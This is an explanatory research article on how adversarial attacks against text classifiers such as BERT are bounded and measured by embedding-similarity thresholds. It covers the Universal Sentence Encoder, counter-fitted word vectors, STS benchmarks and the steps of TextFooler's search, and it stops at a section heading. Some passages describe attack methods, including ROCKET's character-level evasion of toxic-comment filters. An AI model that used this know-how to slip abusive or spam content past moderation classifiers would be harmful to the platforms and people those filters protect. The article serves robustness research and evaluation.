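# Measuring the strength of adversarial attacks on text classifiers by embedding similarity

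## Why text needs its own measure of attack strength

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. An adversarial attack rewrites a correctly labelled text until the classifier gets it wrong, although the true label has not changed. The rewritten text is called an adversarial example. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a short example from an attack on BERT, a 2018 language model, after it was trained to classify film reviews. The attack flipped the model's prediction for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" by changing "film" to "films", which left the reviewer's opinion the same.

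Researchers report the outcome of an attack with two percentages. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example within its rules; attacks skip the texts that the classifier already gets wrong. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right once the attack has run. A worked example in TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source library of text attacks, starts from 200 film reviews. The classifier got 157 of them right (78.5%). The attack fooled it on 128 of those and failed on 29, so the success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%, and the after-attack accuracy is 29/200, or 14.5%. The two are linked:

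after-attack accuracy = accuracy before the attack × (1 − attack success rate)

A classifier's accuracy after an attack can be low simply because it was low before the attack, which is a reason to look at the attack's success rate as well.

An attack's measured success means little unless we know how much rewriting the rules permitted. If an attacker may replace a positive review with a negative one, the classifier's label will change and the attack will count as a success, even though the new label is correct. Researchers therefore limit how much the attacker may change the text, but it is hard to find a unit for that limit.

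### How image research sets the limit

Researchers worked out the standard kind of cap on images. An image is a long list of numbers, and the attacker adds a small amount to each, turning $x$ into $x' = x + \delta$. The rule limits the size of $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The subscript $p$ determines how the size of a change is measured. With $p = 2$, size is ordinary Euclidean length. With $p = \infty$, it is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker cannot change any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$ (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a common choice is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 3% of the brightness range. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that pictures changed by this much look like the originals. At 16/255 some look partly modified, and at 32/255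 the change is obvious and often alters what the picture shows. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image defences, uses only values of $\varepsilon$ that should leave the true label unchanged.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* states the underlying assumption that small changes under the chosen distance do not change the true class. If that holds, one number, $\varepsilon$, both measures how far the attacker may go and ensures that a changed prediction is a mistake. Researchers can then vary $\varepsilon$, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy across its whole range rather than at one point. Text researchers draw similar curves with a similarity score in place of $\varepsilon$.

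Pixel norms have well-known faults. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable but counts as a large change under any such norm, and that two pictures at equal distance from an original can look very different from each other. But they grant that a sufficiently small change under the norm is indistinguishable. The argument about labels needs only this last point, because it means that a small enough $\varepsilon$ allows no change that would alter the correct label, even though the norm also excludes some harmless changes.

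### Why the same limit fails for text

A text is a sequence of symbols, so an attacker can't change a word by 3%. The classifier converts words into lists of numbers, and an attacker could add noise to those, but *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) notes that the result might not correspond to any word. Some attacks replace the noisy numbers with the nearest real word, but two of the four that Xu's group tested tended to produce incoherent strings of words. The smallest possible edit is a single character, and a reader can see it. Morris and colleagues write that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable.

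Edits to text are visible, and even small ones can change its meaning. Changing one letter in the review "the jokes are not funny" gives "the jokes are now funny", which is praise, while replacing every word to get "every gag falls flat" keeps the original verdict. Xu and colleagues make the same point with an added "not" and with an attack that swaps "amazing" for "awful". Fooling a sentiment classifier is trivial, they argue, unless the rules separately require the correct label to stay the same. For images, that requirement follows from visual similarity, but for text it must be stated separately because even one edit can change the correct label.

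### Limiting the change in meaning instead

If the trouble is that symbol counts don't track meaning, the obvious move is to measure meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced the widely used attack TextFooler, gave the definition that much later work follows. For a classifier $F$ and an original text $X$, a valid adversarial example $X_{adv}$ must satisfy

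$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \ge \varepsilon$$

Here Sim is a function that scores how similar two texts are. Jin's group computed this score with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a 2018 model that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding). Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together.

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the minimum similarity allowed, so a larger value gives the attacker less room. The image literature uses the same letter for the maximum distance, where a larger value has the opposite effect. From here on, the minimum similarity is written $\tau$ and called the similarity threshold. Some papers keep the image convention. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), for example, limits a "proxy distance" $\mathcal{G}(x, \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon$. If the distance is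 1 − Sim, the two constraints are equivalent, with $\tau = 1 - \epsilon$. Lowering $\tau$ from 0.9 to 0.8 keeps every rewriting that the attacker could use before and adds more.

The true label appears nowhere in the definition. Jin's group do say in words that people should still give the changed text the same label, but the formula contains only the similarity score. The label comes in through a chain of inference:

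1. The score is at least $\tau$, so the two texts mean the same.
2. The two texts mean the same, so they have the same true label.

Whether people agree with step 1 is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on $\tau$. Whether step 2 holds depends on the task, and Morris and colleagues give a case where it fails. Suppose a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, and an attack replaces "why" with "wherefore". The meaning stays the same, but the true label may well have changed. If it has, a classifier that changes its answer is correct, but the formula would still record a successful attack. The same problem should arise wherever the label depends more on wording than on content, as in guessing a text's author or reading level. Step 2 looks fairly safe for the sentiment and news-topic datasets that most of this research uses.

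Texts can share a label without sharing a meaning, as "the acting is superb" and "the music is superb" do, so a strict similarity limit also rules out some fair attacks.

One could instead ask people directly whether the label still holds. *HateBench* (2025) did this for rewritten hate speech. Annotators checked rewritings of 30 randomly chosen originals to see whether each was still hateful and still targeted the same group. Excluding one paraphrasing attack, 71.4% to 100% of the texts met both conditions, depending on the attack. But an attack may try hundreds of candidate rewritings for a single text, and human judgements are too slow and expensive to use at each step, so an automatic proxy is needed (*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, 2023).

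### Other ways to count the change

Edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) is one of several measures that are older and simpler than embedding similarity. It counts the characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It suits attacks that introduce typos, which readers are expected to correct mentally, but it can be a badly wrong guide to whether the original label still applies. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) ran several attacks on toxic-comment filters and had three annotators rate each sampled result from 0 (the abusive meaning is gone) to 2 (fully preserved). BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words, produced edit distances of about 22 and 31 on the two datasets and a mean rating of 0.35. ROCKET, a crude attack that the group developed, produced edit distances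 above 1,080 and a mean rating of 1.98. Most of that distance came from adding the word "peace" to the end of the comment 180 times.

The share of words changed is easy to compare across texts of different lengths. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews by changing 16.7% of the words, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on longer reviews by changing 6.1%. But this measure treats every changed word equally, so changing "film" to "films" counts as much as changing "amazing" to "awful".

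N-gram overlap measures such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation, count the short runs of words that two texts share. They detect changes in word order that a plain word count would miss. However, a paraphrase that uses different words scores close to zero, and Morris and colleagues note that these measures match human judgement less closely than sentence encoders do.

A fixed synonym list needs no score for the whole text. The attacker may replace a word only with an entry on that word's list, so "awful" can't replace "amazing" as long as the list is sound. But the list ignores context. In an example from Chen and colleagues, PWWS, an attack built on a lexical database, altered an online comment about a toaster. It replaced "toaster" with "wassailer", a fair synonym when the word means a person who proposes toasts, and "place" with "topographic". The list also rules out any rewording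 that doesn't go word by word.

### Four constraints

An attacker may have to preserve more than meaning. Morris and colleagues describe an attack as a search for a text that fools the model and passes a set of yes-or-no constraints of four kinds: semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion. They illustrate all four with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Writing "winter's day" breaks semantics. "Shall I compares thee" breaks grammaticality but keeps the meaning. A version full of stray symbols and misspellings, such as "5umm3r's" for "summer's", breaks overlap, which is similarity in characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar but breaks non-suspicion, because a reader who sees modern slang in old verse may suspect tampering.

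The attacker's situation determines which constraints matter. Someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone distributing an illegal copy of a PDF can let the text look suspicious, because the readers know the file has been altered and don't mind.

A similarity threshold checks whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning. It may also catch some bad grammar or odd phrasing, but not reliably. Morris's group mixed real film reviews with TextFooler's rewrites, all of which had passed a similarity check, and human judges told the two apart with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

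### Do real attackers need to preserve meaning?

Some researchers think the emphasis on closeness is misplaced. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by how much freedom they have. Some would need a change that nobody can detect, others need only preserve the content, look unsuspicious, or deliver some payload, and some can submit anything. The group looked for a real system whose attackers were limited to undetectable changes and could not find a compelling one. A spammer, for instance, writes the message from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble.

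Chen and colleagues brought this argument to text. Someone posting an abusive comment wants it to pass the filter and still be understood by readers as abuse. They consider similarity thresholds an unnecessary restriction, and treat keeping changes small and prose fluent as secondary. Their attack, ROCKET, imitates what such a person would do by putting spaces inside words, dropping or swapping letters, and pasting distracting words around the message. They tested it against a BERT classifier that returned decisions without confidence scores. On a set of computer-generated product reviews, ROCKET succeeded on 97.2% of texts with about 37 queries each, compared with 18.2% and 360 queries for TextFooler. However, BERT-Attack had a higher success rate than ROCKET on several datasets, and ROCKET succeeded on only 1.1% of texts in one spam collection.

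Some adversarial texts must fool a classifier without making human readers suspicious. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, observe that a phishing email has to evade the spam filter and still look plausible to its victim, and that a fake review is useless if readers dismiss it as machine-made. Chen's group concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally.

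The other part concerns the label, where the two sides are closer than the title of Chen's paper suggests. Chen's group ranked preserving the harmful meaning as a top goal, equal to fooling the filter, and their results show why. BERT-Attack got past the filter on 56.8% of texts in one toxic-comment dataset, but a mean rating of 0.35 out of 2 implies that roughly two thirds or more of the sampled texts had lost their abusive meaning, and letting those through is not an error. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey, had already warned that an adversarial example defeats its own purpose if the "should-be" output changes along with the text. Some bound is therefore necessary, but it is an open question whether closeness of the whole text is a good one.

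A similarity limit is a poor description of what spammers do. A comment followed by 180 copies of "peace" would presumably fail any strict limit, even though its label is intact. The limit is easier to defend as an experimental device, since it lets a researcher attack a thousand texts without paying people to read every candidate. Failures within the limit also carry over to realistic attacks to some extent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that a classifier which resists norm-bounded changes to images may still fail against realistic attackers, while one that doesn't resist them will almost certainly fail. The same reasoning should apply to text as long as the label has survived, because an attacker with more freedom could submit the same rewriting if they can find it.

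Later work has mixed the two positions. *Q-FAKER* (2025) runs its attack on Advbench, the collection of security datasets that Chen's group released, but still uses Universal Sentence Encoder similarity to grade the quality of finished examples.

### Two meanings of "attack strength"

The literature uses "strength" to describe both which rewritings the rules allow and an attacker's ability to find one, though these are separate matters. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, increasing "perturbation strength" means allowing a larger change. Elsewhere, a stronger attack is one that searches harder, with more iterations or more queries to the classifier. Some papers also use the word more loosely for any attack that succeeds often, as Chen and colleagues do when they call BERT-Attack "strong". This usage does not distinguish between the two meanings.

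This confusion has misled people about results. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than that of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, which suggested that TextFooler had a better search method. Morris and colleagues separated the effect of the search method from that of the limits by running both methods under the same limits against a BERT classifier of film reviews. They did this once with TextFooler's original loose limits and once with a strict set that raised the similarity thresholds and added a grammar checker.

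| Limits on the rewriting | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 91.1% success, 77 queries | 95.0% success, 3,226 queries |
| Strict | 10.6% success, 27 queries | 12.0% success, 4,432 queries |

GeneticAttack's search did better than TextFooler's under both sets of limits, so TextFooler's advantage had come from looser limits. Using 40 to 160 times as many queries gained between one and four percentage points, while loosening the limits gained more than 80. These results cover only one classifier and two search methods, and a very weak search would do much worse than either.

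Here "attack strength" means how much the attack is allowed to change the text. A lower minimum similarity $\tau$ allows more change, so the attack is stronger. Attack strength does not include search effort, which is the number of queries or iterations the attack uses to search for an adversarial example within that limit.

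## How an embedding turns two texts into a similarity score

In most attacks, the function Sim has two parts. A sentence encoder produces an embedding of each text, and a short formula from school geometry compares the two embeddings. Most problems with a similarity score come from the encoder, which is a trained model and makes errors of its own.

### From a text to 512 numbers

Text attacks most often use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) presented in *Universal Sentence Encoder*. It comes in two versions, and both turn an English text of any length into 512 numbers. The lighter version, a deep averaging network (DAN), works like this:

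1. The program puts the text in lower case, removes the punctuation and splits the text into words.
2. It looks up a stored list of numbers, or vector, for every word and for every pair of neighbouring words.
3. It averages all these vectors into one.
4. A small neural network turns the average into the final 512 numbers.

The heavier version is a transformer, like BERT. It adjusts each word's vector to the surrounding words and their order before combining the vectors, so "cold" can get one vector in "a cold beer" and another in "a cold performance".

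"A triumph." and "A TRIUMPH?!" get the same embedding because preprocessing removes capitals and punctuation. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words and share three of their four word pairs, so the DAN starts from nearly the same average for both. Misspellings can have the opposite effect, making texts with the same meaning look less similar. The released models assign each unknown word one of 400,000 spare vectors by a rule that depends on its spelling, according to a second paper by Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), *Universal Sentence Encoder for English*. A reader easily recognizes "terribel" as "terrible", but the spare vector presumably bears little relation to the vector for "terrible".

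### From two embeddings to one score

An embedding is an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions, and the score depends on the angle between two such arrows. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Angular similarity goes one step further and recovers the angle itself, as a fraction of a half-turn:

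$$\mathrm{ang}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\cos(u, v))}{\pi}$$

In a three-dimensional example, the original text has the embedding $u = (1, 2, 2)$ and the rewritten text has $v = (2, 1, 2)$. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length $\sqrt{1 + 4 + 4} = 3$, so the cosine similarity is 8/(3 × 3) = 8/9, or 0.889. The angle between the vectors is 27.3 degrees, which makes the angular similarity 1 − 27.3/180, or 0.849. Doubling $v$ to $(4, 2, 4)$ changes neither result, because both measures depend only on the vectors' directions.

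The same pair of texts thus has two scores, and the gap between them varies along the scale:

| Cosine similarity | Angle | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.936 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.899 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.856 |
| 0.878 | 28.6° | 0.841 |
| 0.20 | 78.5° | 0.564 |

Cosine similarity changes very little with angle when two texts are close. The range from 0.98 to 1 covers about as large an angle as the range from 0 to 0.20. Two unrelated texts whose embeddings are at a right angle score 0 on the cosine scale but 0.5 on the angular scale, so an angular score of 0.56 indicates little similarity.

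Cer and colleagues used the angular scale for USE because it matched human similarity ratings better on average. Also, the angle produced by several rewritings is never larger than the sum of their separate angles. If one rewriting turns the embedding by 10 degrees and the next turns it by another 10, the total is at most 20 degrees. This isn't true of 1 − cosine. Two turns of 30 degrees in the same direction give 0.134 each, but the combined turn of 60 degrees gives 0.5.

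Either scale gives an attack the same results if the threshold is converted to match. Both scales rank pairs in the same order, so a limit of 0.878 on cosine and a limit of 0.841 on angular similarity admit the same rewritings. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) needed this conversion in *BERT is Robust!* to compare TextFooler's published limit with those of other attacks. Using 0.841 as a cosine limit would have let the attack turn the embedding by up to 32.8 degrees instead of 28.6. A threshold of 0.90 is ambiguous unless its scale is named, since it permits 25.8 degrees on the cosine scale and 18 on the angular one. The second USE paper uses a third scale, minus the angle in radians, on which identical texts score 0 and a pair with cosine 0.878 scores about −0.50.

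### Comparing single words

Attacks apply these formulas both to individual words, comparing each replaced word with its replacement, and to whole texts, comparing the original with the rewriting. Hauser and colleagues write the word score as $\cos_{cv}(w, w')$ and the text score as $\cos_{use}(s, s')$. The two scores come from different models, so 0.9 on one doesn't indicate the same degree of similarity as 0.9 on the other.

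Ordinary word vectors are unsuitable for the word check because they can place opposites close together. Models such as GloVe learn a word's vector from the contexts in which it appears in large collections of text, on the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. They do, but opposites also share contexts. For example, people write "an expensive restaurant" and "an inexpensive restaurant" in nearly the same surroundings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive", which include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". If an attack drew its "synonyms" from such a list, it would turn complaints into praise, and each one would be counted as a success.

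Counter-fitting repairs the vectors after training. It starts from finished word vectors and two lists, one of synonym pairs and one of antonym pairs, and then nudges the vectors to reduce the sum of three costs. With $d = 1 - \cos$ as the distance between two words and a prime for the new vectors, the costs are:

$$\text{repel} = \sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\ 1 - d(v'_i, v'_j))$$

$$\text{attract} = \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d(v'_i, v'_j)$$

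$$\text{preserve} = \sum_{\text{old neighbours}} \max(0,\ d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j))$$

The repel term for a pair of antonyms reaches zero once their vectors are at a right angle. Their cosine is then 0, so any positive threshold rejects swapping one for the other. The attract term reaches zero only when the vectors of two synonyms point in the same direction. The preserve term penalises words that were close together before and have drifted apart, which keeps the other two terms from destroying other information in the vectors. Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, and a full run took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

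Counter-fitting improves some word vectors more than others. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning alone, it raised the rank correlation between GloVe vectors and the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58. A better starting set of vectors rose from 0.69 to 0.74, while individual annotators averaged 0.78. The lists held 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, so many antonym pairs must have been missing. Moving a listed word also moves its neighbours, which corrected some errors outside the lists, but others remained. For example, "breakfast" was still far too close to "dinner". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a successor method, Attract-Repel, and criticised counter-fitting for moving each listed pair without regard to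 the two words' positions relative to all the others.

Another limitation of counter-fitted embeddings is that each word has the same vector in every sentence, so the similarity score between two words, like a fixed synonym list, does not change with context.

### Comparing whole texts

The text-level check is supposed to supply the missing context. It uses USE or, in later work, an encoder built on BERT.

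An encoder's similarity scores depend largely on how it was trained. Cer and colleagues trained USE on three tasks at once. One, modelled on an earlier system called Skip-Thought, links a sentence to the sentences around it in running text from Wikipedia, news and forums. Another matches a remark in a conversation with its reply. The third uses sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which are labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. None of these tasks directly trains the encoder to rate how similar two texts are. Cer and colleagues checked its similarity scores against human ratings after training.

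Other researchers train directly on human similarity ratings. Around 2018, the usual method was to freeze a pretrained encoder and train an extra layer on top to predict the rating. *Direct Network Transfer* (2018) instead trained the whole encoder to make the cosine between two embeddings match the human rating, and found that this worked better for most of the encoders and datasets tested.

Adversarial texts that pass a strict text-level check can still fail a fairly lenient word-level one. Hauser and colleagues examined four attacks, including BAE, which uses BERT to suggest words that fit a gap. BAE had the strictest text-level limit of the four (a USE cosine of at least 0.936) and no word-level limit. It succeeded on 14.27% of news items and 31.50% of Yelp reviews, but these rates fell to 0.32% and 0.41% when Hauser's group also required a counter-fitted cosine of at least 0.5 for each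 swapped word. The word-level check may have rejected some good paraphrases, but the group's human raters gave BAE's swaps the lowest marks of the four attacks, so most of the rejections were probably correct.

### How researchers test an encoder

The usual test is the STS Benchmark (for semantic textual similarity), which Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. It consists of English sentence pairs from a yearly competition, each with a human rating from 0 to 5. For the competition's 2017 pairs, five crowd workers rated each pair and the organisers averaged their marks. The instructions tied the marks to examples:

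- 5, the same meaning: "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin".
- 4, only unimportant details differ: two boys play video games, with or without a mention of the couch they sit on.
- 2, not equivalent but some details in common: "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together".
- 0, nothing in common: a dog running through snow and a racing driver in mud.

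The encoder's result is the Pearson correlation between its scores and the human ratings over all test pairs. The correlation is 1 if the scores and ratings rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Morris and colleagues cite scores of 0.782 for USE and 0.865 for a BERT model fine-tuned to predict similarity. Both are historical figures from 2018. The first transformer version of USE scored 0.782, and the DAN version scored 0.719. In their second paper, Cer and colleagues report 0.766 and 0.717 for the updated models. Attack papers that cite 0.782 may therefore use a weaker model than the one that achieved that score.

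Even 0.78 is a modest result, because crude methods also do well on this kind of test. *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (2018) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 from averaging the word vectors in each sentence, which ignores word order, using three standard sets of vectors. The DAN version of USE got 0.76. In the 2017 competition, the organisers' baseline recorded only which words occur in each sentence, yet it averaged 0.54 across the main tracks and would have placed 23rd among 44 full entries. Most of the test therefore rewards an encoder for detecting that two sentences are about the same thing.

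### Why a good correlation says little about near-identical texts

Evaluating an attack means comparing a review with a slightly changed version of itself, not with an unrelated text. The encoder therefore has to distinguish a harmless change from one that alters the meaning, which on the STS scale means telling a 5 from a 4 or a 3. The benchmark's sentence pairs cover the whole scale, with average ratings between 2.3 and 3.5 depending on the year of the data, so an encoder can reach a high correlation with the ratings just by separating the top of the scale from the bottom.

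A little statistics shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that an encoder's score follows the human rating along a straight line, plus random error of constant size, and that the correlation over all pairs is $r$. Now keep only pairs whose human ratings spread a fraction $u$ as widely. Among these the correlation is

$$r_u = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

For $r = 0.782$ and ratings with one-fifth the spread, $r_u$ is about 0.24. The correlation drops because the encoder's errors stay the same size while the differences it must detect become smaller than those errors.

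The 2017 competition included a rough test of how a narrow range of similarity affects correlation. One track paired English sentences with Spanish sentences of every degree of similarity. Another paired English sentences with their Spanish translations, many of them made by machine, so most pairs were close in meaning and the average rating was 4.0. The best correlation was 0.83 on the first track and 0.34 on the second. The narrow range can't account for the whole drop, because the translation pairs also had much longer sentences and were rated by a single annotator instead of five. Cer and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign of how hard fine distinctions are, and suggested that Pearson correlation might be the wrong measure for that track.

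In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) left similarity benchmarks out of their evaluation of encoders for attacks, arguing that such benchmarks don't contain the kind of sentence that attacks produce.

### Scores from different encoders

An encoder's correlation with human ratings also stays the same if you halve all its scores or add 0.3 to each. Two encoders can therefore do equally well on the STS Benchmark and still give quite different scores to the same pair of texts, so their benchmark results don't help in choosing a threshold.

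A pilot study in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), shows the difference. It scored the output of five attacks with USE, SimCSE (a BERT-based sentence encoder from 2021) and BERTScore. BERTScore matches the two texts word by word using BERT's vectors, so it doesn't produce a single embedding for each text. The maximum score is 100.

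| Attack | BERTScore | SimCSE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 95.7 | 95.6 | 86.1 |
| BAE | 95.1 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| PWWS | 94.7 | 95.5 | 86.3 |
| TextFooler | 96.0 | 95.2 | 86.5 |
| Genetic attack (faster variant) | 95.3 | 95.4 | 85.8 |

The average rewriting from each of these attacks would pass a threshold of 90 under BERTScore or SimCSE and fail it under USE. Subtracting nine points to correct for the difference would not make the measures equivalent, because they also rank the attacks differently. BAE has the highest score of the five under USE and the lowest under SimCSE. The attacks differ by only about a point, so the ranking deserves limited weight.

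Researchers also can't use the averages to convert a threshold from one encoder to another. Later experiments in the same paper found USE scores mostly above 93 and SimCSE scores between about 45 and 61, the reverse of the pilot's order. Whatever the cause, anyone who switches encoders has to find a new threshold on their own texts, because copying one from another paper would change the strength of the attack by an unknown amount.

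### Antonyms and negation

The worst error in a similarity check is a high score for a text whose meaning has been reversed. Herel and colleagues found that changing "This movie is so good" to "This movie is so bad" gave a USE cosine similarity of 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.89 they got by changing "good" to "tasty", which is an odd word for a movie but still positive.

Their explanation is the one Mrkšić's group gave for single words, applied to sentences. Part of USE's training relates a sentence to its context, and BERT learned to predict missing words from their context. "Good" and "bad" fit the same contexts, so this training gives them similar embeddings. USE was also trained on labelled contradictions, which should have moved the embeddings apart, but evidently the effect was too weak for this pair.

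Herel's group built a replacement, the Semantics-Preserving Encoder, by averaging the embeddings from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data such as Yelp reviews and emotions. It scored the "bad" sentence 0.63 and the "tasty" sentence 0.95. These two sentences were picked to illustrate a point, so they don't test the encoder, and it is debatable whether "tasty" deserves 0.95 for a film. An encoder made of sentiment classifiers may also share weaknesses with the sentiment classifier under attack. If a change that preserves the meaning fools both, the encoder will give it a low score and so exclude a valid adversarial example.

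The evidence on negation is less direct. *One Model to Rule them all* (2017), describing the STS task, notes that a single similarity score takes no account of features such as negation. The STS rating scale partly supports this. Flying out of a nest and flying into it are opposite events, but the scale uses this pair as its example of a 2 because both sentences mention birds and a nest. An encoder that reproduced human STS ratings perfectly would still give contradictory sentences partial credit. That is reasonable for a measure of shared content, but a sentiment label can depend entirely on the content that differs.

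The "good" and "bad" figures date from 2022 and describe an encoder from 2018, so they don't show how a 2026 encoder would score the same pair. A researcher who adopts a newer encoder would do well to test it first on a few dozen antonym swaps and added "not"s. The old figures still matter because the 2018 encoder is still in use. Q-FAKER, the 2025 attack mentioned earlier, scores its finished examples with USE.

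### Dilution in long texts

Both versions of USE combine the vectors of all the words in a text. In a long text, each word contributes only a small share, so changing one word barely changes the result.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for an idealised encoder that just adds up word vectors. Let a text have $n$ words whose vectors all have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, and replace one word with another that is also at right angles to the rest. If the old and new words have cosine $c$ with each other, the cosine between the two texts is

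$$1 - \frac{1 - c}{n}$$

In the least favourable case, the new word is unrelated to the old one and $c = 0$. The table applies the formula to this case, using the average text lengths that Zhou and colleagues report for five common datasets. The last column shows how many such swaps still pass a cosine limit of 0.95.

| Dataset | Average words | Cosine after one unrelated swap | Unrelated swaps allowed at 0.95 |
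|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review phrases) | 10 | 0.900 | 0 |
| MR (short film reviews) | 21 | 0.952 | 1 |
| AG News (news items) | 37 | 0.973 | 1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 133 | 0.992 | 6 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 234 | 0.996 | 11 |

Scores from real encoders will differ from these figures. Word vectors in practice are far from perpendicular, so most swaps would lower the similarity score even less. But two other factors could make it fall more. A transformer adjusts every word's vector to its context, so one swap can also shift the vectors of neighbouring words, and the DAN passes its average through a further network that may enlarge small differences. The arithmetic shows the direction of the effect and roughly how it depends on text length, but its strength in a particular encoder has to be measured.

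In this simple model, a limit on the whole text acts like a limit on the share of words that the attacker may replace. A long review can absorb more changes, but its label often depends on a handful of words, and eleven swaps are more than enough to replace them. The same $\tau$ is also stricter on datasets of shorter texts. At 0.95, the attacker can't make even one unrelated swap in an average SST-2 phrase, but can rewrite every judgement in many IMDB reviews.

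The word-level check doesn't suffer from dilution, because it compares only two words. Attacks that use both checks are therefore less likely to change a text's meaning, but they still can. Zhou and colleagues print an IMDB example from TextFooler, which draws its replacements from counter-fitted vectors and then applies USE to the text. TextFooler changed "greatest" to "worst" in a review that begins "This is the greatest movie ever". The printed passage has 24 words, and at that length the simple model gives a cosine of 0.958 after any single swap, even between unrelated words.

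## How attack programs apply the threshold

The definition $\mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \ge \tau$ compares a finished rewriting with the original. An attack program, however, builds the rewriting one word at a time and checks similarity many times along the way. The changes a threshold permits depend on which two stretches of text the program compares at each step. Published attacks differ on this, even when their thresholds are similar.

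### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler, the 2019 attack by Jin and colleagues, is the natural example because later attacks copied much of it. The attacker can send texts to the classifier and see the predicted label and confidence, but cannot see the model's inner workings.

The program first ranks the words of the text by importance. It deletes each word in turn and scores it by how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion also flips the label, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label. Suppose a classifier's confidence that a review is positive falls from 0.95 to 0.40 when "superb" is deleted. Its confidence in "negative" rises by the same 0.55, so "superb" scores 1.10. A word whose deletion lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 scores 0.05.

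The program then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, a step Jin's group included to protect the grammar. The stop-word list in TextAttack's version of TextFooler also contains "not", "no" and "never", so that version can't reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing one of those words.

Ranking words is part of the search effort because it doesn't change which rewritings the rules allow, but it greatly affects how well the attack works. When Jin's group chose words at random and changed the same share of them, BERT's after-attack accuracy on short film reviews was 68.3% instead of 11.5%.

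Next, the program works down the ranking. For each word it does the following:

1. It looks up the 50 nearest words in the counter-fitted space and drops any whose cosine with the original word is below a word threshold.
2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, scores the result with USE, and drops the candidate if the score is below $\tau$.
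4. It sends the surviving texts to the classifier.
5. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original text, and the attack has succeeded.
6. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence most, provided one lowers it at all, and goes on to the next word.

Attack programs apply the similarity threshold at step 3, before sending a candidate to the classifier, so rejected candidates use no queries. In examples from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler with this check replaced "place" in "melrose place" with "spot", and "expressive" with "affective". Without the check, it replaced them with "mise" and "diction".

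The program looks for the most similar text only on the last swap. On every earlier swap, it takes whichever permitted word does the most damage, even if that word barely meets the limit. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler and the three other attacks they studied tend to choose replacements with low word similarity. An attack will therefore use the extra room that a loose limit allows.

### Where 0.841 comes from

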